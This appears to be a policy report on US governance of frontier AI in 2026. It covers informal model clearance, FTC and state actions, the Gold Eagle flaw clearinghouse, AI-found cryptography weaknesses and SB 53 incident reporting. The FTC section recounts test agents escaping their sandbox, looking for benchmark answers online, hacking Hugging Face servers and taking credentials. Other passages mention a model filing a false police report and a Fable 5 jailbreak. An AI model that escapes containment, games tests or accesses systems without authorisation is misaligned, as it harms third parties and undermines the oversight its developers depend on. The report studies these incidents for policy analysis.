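OpenAI could lawfully have launched on 26 June. But Commerce had just shut down Anthropic's flagship model, Fable 5, over a jailbreak, and the model was still offline. A company in OpenAI's position would think hard before refusing a government request, so the label "de facto licence" fits this release fairly well. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contrasted its voluntary arrangement with Anthropic's treatment, but OpenAI's cooperation began in the weeks before the Fable order and may have had several motives. OpenAI also wanted a repeatable process for future releases and had an interest in helping to shape it.

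One release is weak evidence for a licensing system. Outsiders do not know how many models the government has reviewed since August, or whether it has asked another company to wait. The two companies that declined to sign the accord have faced no reported penalty. A licensing authority could also refuse permission to release a model, and the government has not yet publicly tested whether a developer would obey a request to hold back a finished model for months.

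An informal process is in some respects worse for developers than a licence, because a licensing statute would normally set criteria and deadlines and let a court review a refusal. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could use an informal process to favour allies, for instance by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or by delaying a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested. It gives no evidence that either has happened. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

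The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of regulation, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes Michael's threat as possible jawboning, in which officials press private companies through threats instead of formal powers. Companies negotiate and agree to "voluntary" terms because they otherwise face undefined sanctions. Cato is especially worried about speech. People use AI models to write, argue and find information, and an administration that can withhold a model for being dangerous could also withhold one it considers too "woke" or accuses of spreading misinformation.

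In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten enforcement to coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech that the government dislikes. A request to delay a model over its hacking ability would be hard to challenge under that ruling, because it does not target a viewpoint. A company could much more easily challenge a demand to change a model's political answers in return for clearance, if it could prove that the demand was made. Constitutional claims remain available even against export controls, so Cato goes too far when it writes that a company cannot turn to the courts. But private requests leave little evidence for such a claim, and a developer that depends on the next clearance has good reason not to sue.

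The administration has responded to this kind of criticism mostly in general terms. The order disclaims licensing, and officials keep describing the framework as voluntary. In September Michael favored letting companies develop products and enforcing existing laws when something goes wrong over the European approach of regulating products in advance, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He also doubted that any regulation would have prevented the recent cyberattack by an OpenAI model. On 4 November he promised that the force would soon publish all the laws that apply to AI developers, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write rules that could kill the industry, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

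His argument is somewhat persuasive against a slow, general licensing system, but it applies poorly to the GPT-5.6 release, because officials intervened before the launch and without citing any existing law. A list of the laws that bind developers would also not address Cato's main complaint, because Cato wants to know which rules bind the government.

### Will developers keep sharing?

The models without safeguards that developers give CAISI are the versions most likely to produce alarming results. This strengthens the Atlantic Council's warning that developers will share less if what they share can lead to a shutdown.

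Suppose a company finds a jailbreak and thinks that reporting it carries a one-in-ten chance of a 19-day shutdown like the one in June. Its expected loss from reporting is 1.9 days of sales. If it thinks that staying silent carries a one-in-twenty chance of discovery and the same shutdown, its expected loss from silence is 0.95 days of sales. A company that cared only about sales would keep quiet. The government could change that calculation by making reporting less risky for companies or by punishing concealment more heavily.

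American aviation does both. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an accidental violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually still avoid a fine or suspension.

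CAISI could do for AI what NASA does for aviation, but it is currently too close to the enforcers. CAISI and BIS both answer to the commerce secretary, who signed the Fable 5 letter. Executive Order 14409 says the government's access to covered models should be subject to limits on "use" and disclosure, so the framework may stop officials from using test results against the developer that supplied them. But a company outside the briefings has no way to know. Removing names would also help much less than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, because a description of a frontier model's flaw would often identify its developer.

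The counterargument is that a developer can withdraw voluntary cooperation whenever it becomes inconvenient. A company that shares its model early risks a delay like OpenAI's, while a rival that doesn't share can launch on schedule. The temptation to withdraw grows with the money at stake, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations near $1 trillion when OpenAI accepted its delay. If the government promised never to act on what it learned, it would probably learn more but would have no way to protect the public from a developer that refused to fix a serious flaw.

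Aviation offers little support for relying on voluntary reports alone. The FAA licenses pilots and certifies aircraft, and airlines must report accidents. Confidential voluntary reports add to the information the government can already demand. A comparable system for AI would require developers to report serious incidents. It would protect developers that report promptly and fix the flaw, and penalize only those that conceal incidents or refuse to act.

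The force's warning about delayed notification goes partly in that direction, because it threatens companies that stay silent. In his account of Fable 5, Michael also blames Anthropic for refusing to withdraw the model, not for the jailbreak itself. But neither statement includes protection for a company that reports early. Michael is now designing the reporting system while threatening export controls against companies that do not cooperate. A developer with bad news has to guess whether he would accept a prompt report and a proposed repair as cooperation, or expect the developer to take the model offline first.

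## Consumer protection enforcement: the FTC and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By the end of that summer, the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, using its power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. It can use this power against most companies without first finding that a model is dangerous, but it usually acts after something has gone wrong.

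### How a test became a break-in

To measure how well several models could hack, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards in its public products. The test environment was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got out, looked for the test's answers online and broke into Hugging Face to find them. They also shared discoveries, although they were meant to work separately. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

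OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The known harm to customers was small. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the customer content accessed consisted of five datasets, apparently connected to the test, and that the customer records were technical data about searches. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

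OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff traced an alert to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that it could continue |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, repaired it and resumed testing |
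| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert, connected it to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion itself. It had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's account of its initial response describes notices to Hugging Face and other affected companies but mentions no government agency. A week after the public disclosure, Sam Altman was due to meet officials at the White House, Treasury and Commerce Department, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during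 model testing* (2026).

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and restricted access to its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI now isolates risky tests more strictly and monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI announced these changes without an order from any agency, and that two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

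Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said its models had hacked three organizations during tests. Meta said a configuration mistake had let a model reach the internet and hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In October, Anthropic said one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false murder report, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*.

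### What the FTC would have to prove

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices and unfair ones, and the FTC can bring a case on either ground.

To establish deception, the FTC must show that a company made a claim or left something out in a way that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that the point was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. A voluntary safety promise can therefore become enforceable. Even if no law requires a developer to monitor its tests, the FTC can sue if the developer falsely tells customers that it does.

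In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC could enforce the commitments developers made at the White House in September. That is plausible for a specific commitment, such as having an outside auditor check the monitoring. But the FTC would need to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and probably few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's audit arrangements.

A promise about disclosure might be a better basis for a deception case. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting rogue behaviour by its models and said it would favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Thomas reports in *Arizona investigating OpenAI, other firms over possible rogue agents*. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public, according to Sài Gòn Giải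 Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. If the framework covered the other incidents, the failure to disclose them could support such a case. OpenAI could answer that some were trivial, still under review or outside the framework.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Hugging Face's users could not have avoided the break-in because they had no part in the test. Substantial injury is harder to show because the agents reached so little customer data. The FTC would probably have to rely on the harm that could easily have happened, since the agents held credentials for important parts of Hugging Face's systems.

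Testing without safeguards also has benefits, so the FTC would need to show that OpenAI could have run the test more safely. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is of limited help to the FTC, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is better evidence, because stopping it required no new technology.

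FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested a simpler route in September. He said that developers who instruct agents should be liable for the harm, and that audit trails showed the systems were following instructions, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. OpenAI's account only partly supports his claim about instructions. The company told its agents to solve hacking problems, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and some of the agents' written reasoning described the attack as probably unauthorized. This disagreement hardly matters in a Section 5 case, because the FTC does not have to prove intent. Ferguson also suggested that the FTC could use its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches.

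### Subpoenas, orders and fines

The FTC usually investigates with a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

Section 6(b) of the Act separately lets the FTC order companies to supply information for a study, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. The FTC sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and three large technology companies in January 2024 to examine their partnerships, and published a staff report a year later. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about chatbots' effects on children and teenagers (Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025)). Recipients of its October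 2026 orders on personalized pricing and compensation had 45 days to answer (National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*).

If investigators find a violation, the company can settle or the FTC can bring a case, either before its own administrative judge or in federal court. An order can ban a practice, require a security programme and make the company pay for outside assessments. FTC data-security orders commonly last 20 years. For a frontier developer, an order might require sealed test environments, continuous monitoring and a record of who can stop a test. The FTC does not always have to wait for harm. It can also ask a court for an injunction when a company is about to break the law, but it would have to convince a judge with evidence of the coming violation.

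The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first violation of Section 5. It can seek civil penalties, now more than $50,000 per violation, in three main situations:

- the company violated an earlier FTC order
- it knowingly broke a specific FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices
- it knew that the FTC had already ruled the same practice unlawful in a contested case against someone else

Fines for violating an FTC order can be very large. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. No FTC rule covers the containment of frontier models during tests, so a first case over the Hugging Face incident would probably bring no fine. The FTC's power to recover money for consumers is also limited. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not get refunds through the court injunctions it had long used for that purpose, so the agency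 has to use a slower procedure.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The announcement came a day after leading developers signed the White House accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). A senior FTC official told Reuters that the inquiry covered the whole industry and included METR, a non-profit that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to examine incidents.

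On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, drawing on Axios, reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also requested marketing materials, which it would need to compare the companies' public claims with their records. The FTC planned to send demands to other organizations later.

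On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not confirm whether OpenAI was one of those companies, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). OpenAI told Axios that safety remained a priority and that it would cooperate constructively. Anthropic warned in its share-offering documents, published the same day, that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC had announced no legal action against either company by early November, and it does not appear to have announced any by the start of December.

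### Rytr: an order that lasted a year

The FTC's case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, shows how quickly the agency can impose a remedy and then withdraw it. In September 2024 the FTC announced a proposed settlement along with its complaint, which alleged that customers could use the tool to produce fake product reviews. The settlement order became final in December 2024 and stopped Rytr from selling a service for generating reviews. A year later the FTC, by then under Ferguson, cancelled the order.

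The FTC's order against Rytr became final three months after the complaint because Rytr had already agreed to settle. A company that fights can delay the outcome for years. The FTC filed a complaint against LabMD, a medical laboratory, in 2013 over weak data security. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the resulting order because the order required reasonable security without identifying specific practices to stop. An order requiring OpenAI to test its models "safely" could fail for the same reason.

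Ferguson dissented from the Rytr settlement in 2024, arguing that punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool for what customers might do with it stretched the FTC's authority and could discourage innovation. His objection has less force in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI ran the models itself and they caused an actual break-in. It would apply more directly if the FTC sued a developer over a jailbreak that nobody had yet used to hurt anyone. Section 5 allows cases based on likely injury, but the current chairman has been reluctant to bring them against AI companies before harm occurs.

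### Why the fit is poor

Section 5 works best when investigators can compare a promise with a company's records, but many dangerous capabilities involve no broken promise. If a developer truthfully announced that its model could help someone make a pathogen, the FTC would have no obvious deception case. To bring an unfairness case, the FTC would have to predict the likely harm and weigh it against the model's benefits to everyone else.

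The FTC has some technical staff but no model-testing team like CAISI's. It could hire experts or ask CAISI for help, though asking CAISI might make developers warier of its tests. METR investigated the models' behaviour with Redwood Research, another research group, but it might not be a suitable adviser because the FTC has included it in the inquiry.

The FTC's investigation has also moved too slowly to help contain the incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and had shut down the research model by 25 July, but the FTC did not send its demands for documents until 14 October, 85 days after the disclosure. The demands could still reveal incidents that OpenAI has kept private and lead to lasting rules for its tests.

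Some states moved faster using their own consumer protection laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to examine whether its controls had violated state law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

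California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). These claims are separate from any report OpenAI owed under SB 53, the state's incident-reporting law. The Unfair Competition Law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, even for a first offence. The complaint also shows how much an investigator depends on the company's cooperation. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI had said earlier that it looked forward to providing information. No court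 has ruled on the allegations.

### Could prosecutors use the hacking laws?

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. The FBI had announced no investigation of the incidents by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who violated criminal law, but he did not say whether OpenAI might have done so. The officials had evidently considered the statute but gave no public sign of applying it to OpenAI.

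Schneier asks why OpenAI should escape charges when the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, was also an experiment that got out of control. A court convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, under the same statute. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Morris intended the damage. But he did intend his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside the test.

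Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. But recklessness in the hacking statute mostly concerns the damage that follows an intentional intrusion, so prosecutors would still have to attribute the intrusion itself to a person or the company. The warnings of May and June show that OpenAI staff knew agents were getting around controls, but not that anyone expected or wanted them to enter Hugging Face. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, considers it a "pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the hacks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents.

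Arizona has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies under state law, over what Attorney General Kris Mayes called the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents. Mayes announced the investigation on 18 November and did not name the other companies or the banks.

### The same power and alleged bias

The Cato Institute objects that the FTC also intends to treat ideological bias in AI models as a possible deceptive practice. A narrow version of this policy would be ordinary consumer protection against, for example, a company that advertised a model as politically neutral while secretly training it to favour one party. A broader version would let officials decide which answers are biased and then treat a company's general claims of accuracy or fairness as deceptive. This would raise serious First Amendment problems, because the government would be judging the content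 of political speech.

A company has better protection against the FTC than it had against the Commerce Department's letter on Fable 5. The FTC must eventually state its allegations and prove them, and the company can appeal to a court. But an investigation can put pressure on a company long before then. Anthropic had to warn investors about the costs of the inquiry while preparing to sell shares, before the FTC had accused it of anything. The FTC had only two commissioners in October, Ferguson and Mark Meador, and Ferguson is also a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force.

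## Defensive measures: the response to AI discoveries in software and cryptography

The FTC and the Commerce Department used their powers on the companies that build frontier models. A government can also protect what a model could attack without restricting the model itself. US agencies tried this twice in 2026, first with software flaws and then with weaknesses in encryption. In both cases, AI developers revealed the problem themselves and supported the response.

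### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to a limited group of organizations, with large banks among the first, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that some AI companies have held back their most advanced models for this reason.

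After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, write a patch and get the patch to everyone who runs the software. Attackers can now use AI to exploit a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In March the security firm Mandiant said that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days.

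Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as a response to Mythos and similar models. The order covers both voluntary model review and the defence of computer systems. As published in the Federal Register, it gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance for civilian federal systems. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws.

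### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It was operating by then, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It is meant to stop agencies and companies from duplicating each other's scans, check which reported flaws are real, and get the worst ones patched first.

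Suppose a bank uses an AI model to find a flaw in an open-source library that thousands of companies rely on. The bank can report the flaw through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Automated tools analyse and rank the report. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then work with the library's maintainers on a patch, and the clearinghouse alerts the agencies and companies that need the patch.

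Every step is voluntary. The bank can keep the flaw to itself, and Gold Eagle can't make the maintainers fix it or make a power company install the fix. The day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system at risk. Bessent answered that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

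It is hard to tell whether Gold Eagle works, because as of early December the government does not appear to have published a count of the flaws fixed under it. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security warned in August that without a baseline "nobody will ever know if this helped". Lightwell, a private clearinghouse that IBM and Red Hat launched in June, says it has fixed more than 400 new flaws in Java libraries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. The comparison is imperfect because Lightwell has $5 billion in backing and writes patches for its own customers, while Gold Eagle mostly coordinates other people's work.

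Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle could help most by distributing patches and telling operators which to install first, since the government knows a lot about what foreign hackers are targeting. They doubted that it would receive reports of more than a small fraction of new flaws, because most researchers report directly to whoever maintains the software. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also called a central store of unpatched flaws a "juicy target" for hackers.

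Funding and legal protection are also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Companies that share information about flaws rely on protections in a 2015 law. When Gold Eagle started, those protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. A company deciding whether to report a flaw in its own product would want to know whether the report could appear in a lawsuit.

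### Published and unpublished findings in cryptography

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common systems for exchanging keys and signing data. NIST therefore published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

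AI models produced several findings about cryptography in 2026, and news coverage often mixed them up.

| Findings | What they concern | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July results, published | HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and a shortened version of the AES cipher | None on systems in use |
| Anthropic's lattice papers, published on 30 November | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | None at real key sizes, where older attacks are faster |
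| Weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported privately | Unnamed cryptography now in use on the internet | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to US agencies |

The July results appear in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anthropic showed the lattice work to outside cryptographers before publishing it (Knodel, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, 2026). Their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the new attack would need more computation than known attacks on the two standards.

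The private reports prompted the official warnings. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, and they are withholding their methods.

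*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the main clues outsiders have used to try to work out which algorithms are involved. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer may be able to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that someone had broken one of them, P-256, though to cryptographers "broken" can mean only that an attack is easier than it should be. Officials had briefed Cloudflare, and its chief executive advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well. No agency has confirmed any of this.

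### What officials said in December

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems hold classified data or serve intelligence and military operations. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the guidance told operators to find and remove several algorithms that the government does not approve for such systems, including some widely used by websites and cryptocurrencies. The guidance did not say anyone had broken them. Larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, could serve as a stopgap. Operators should isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

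That same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office confirmed that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies endorsed the guidance within hours.

NIST (2026) followed on 3 December, saying that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's results and telling organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration. It also plans to retire the older standards sooner but has not set new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Soghoian notes that NIST's statement of confidence seems to concern only the published lattice work. The companies' statement two days later filled that gap, but only with their own assurances.

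Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also responded on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He thought Britain's existing timetable, under which the most important services are due to switch by 2031 and everything else by 2035, was still sufficient. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

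### Whom the powers bind

Federal agencies had several ways to order changes to the government's own systems, but very few that reached private companies.

| Power | Who uses it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Binding operational directives | CISA | Civilian federal agencies |
| Authority over national security systems | NSA | Agencies that own or operate these systems, and suppliers through their contracts |
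| Technical standards | NIST | Civilian agencies; companies adopt them by choice or under a contract |
| Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 | The president | Federal agencies |

A binding directive can set short deadlines. In 2021, for example, CISA ordered civilian agencies to fix a list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, generally within two weeks for recent ones. The NSA's December call was phrased as advice, but it was backed by firm requirements. A deadline under the agency's list of approved algorithms fell on 1 January, less than a month after the call (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

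The White House's June order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires agencies to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031. They have until 2035 to finish the rest.

Private hospitals and banks received only advice. The agencies' joint statement contained no timelines or technical requirements for companies, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Federal standards still influence the private sector, because a company that sells network equipment to both the Pentagon and hospitals has good reason to build a single version. A few large technology companies can also change the cryptography for everyone who uses their products. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs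 in Cryptography*.

### Why the response was quick

Four American bodies and a British one issued warnings or advice within about two days, and none of them had to threaten anyone. But OpenAI and Anthropic say only that they made their discoveries "in recent months" and reported them promptly. They have kept the exact dates secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had known for days or months before 2 December.

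The information was unusually easy to act on. A weakness in an encryption algorithm is more specific than a jailbreak, and mathematicians can check the argument line by line or try the attack on a small key. The NSA employs many people who can do this, and the British agency could make its own assessment. By contrast, when Amazon reported its jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the jailbreak would help an attacker.

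Officials also had a plan ready. In 2022, President Biden told agencies to list their vulnerable systems and aim to finish migrating by 2035. By the time the companies made their reports, the new standards were two years old and Trump's June order had set deadlines, so officials mostly had to tell people to do the same things sooner.

Finally, the companies that supplied the information lost little by doing so. No agency publicly delayed or restricted their models, and both companies said they were themselves strengthening safeguards against cryptographic attacks. They also moved up the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Organizations that have to replace old software and hardware will bear most of the cost.

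### The costs of secrecy

The officials who knew which algorithms were weak did not tell the people who had to replace them. Soghoian argues that this silence caused panic and could lead to a rushed upgrade that costs more and takes important systems offline. An engineer who can replace only one system this month would want to know whether to start with RSA or elliptic curves. The argument for silence is that naming the weak algorithms would show attackers where to look, and other laboratories may soon have models that can find the same weaknesses. That argument became somewhat weaker once the NSA published a list of algorithms to remove, because attackers can already get a hint from the list, while defenders still can't tell for certain which algorithms are weak.

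The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. A weakness that an AI company reports could help with both jobs. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for spying, but Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. No public evidence shows that the NSA exploited these weaknesses, but a developer that reports another one has to trust the agency to put defence first.

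### Dangers without a ready remedy

NIST asked cryptographers for proposals for the replacement standards in 2016 and published the first finished ones eight years later. If AI models had found the same weaknesses in 2016, the NSA could have told people to use larger keys or isolate their systems, but it would have had no approved post-quantum standard to offer them.

Even good replacement encryption cannot undo all the damage. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and new encryption cannot protect files they have already copied. The replacement may also become weaker over time. Anthropic said its lattice papers "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the basis of two of the new standards. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that this risk is one reason the NSA wants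 systems that can change algorithms easily.

A model that helped an amateur make a pathogen would be much harder to defend against than one that found flaws in software or cryptography. Health agencies could prepare tests, vaccines and treatments, but they could not protect a whole population within a week, and a new pathogen might have no vaccine at all. Until those defences existed, the government would have to limit access to the model. That would require the developer's agreement or a power such as export control, which restricts American users only incidentally.

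## State law: incident reports under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In the federal cases, officials mostly learned of a danger because a company, its business partner or its victim chose to report it. California now requires some of this reporting. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report serious incidents, and the risks of models they use internally, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes.

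*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, explains that under the law companies are meant to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies are meant to check their claims. In the law's first year, California had few ways to check them.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer is "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as large. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders cannot easily tell whom the law covers.

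A frontier developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out that behaviour

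A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

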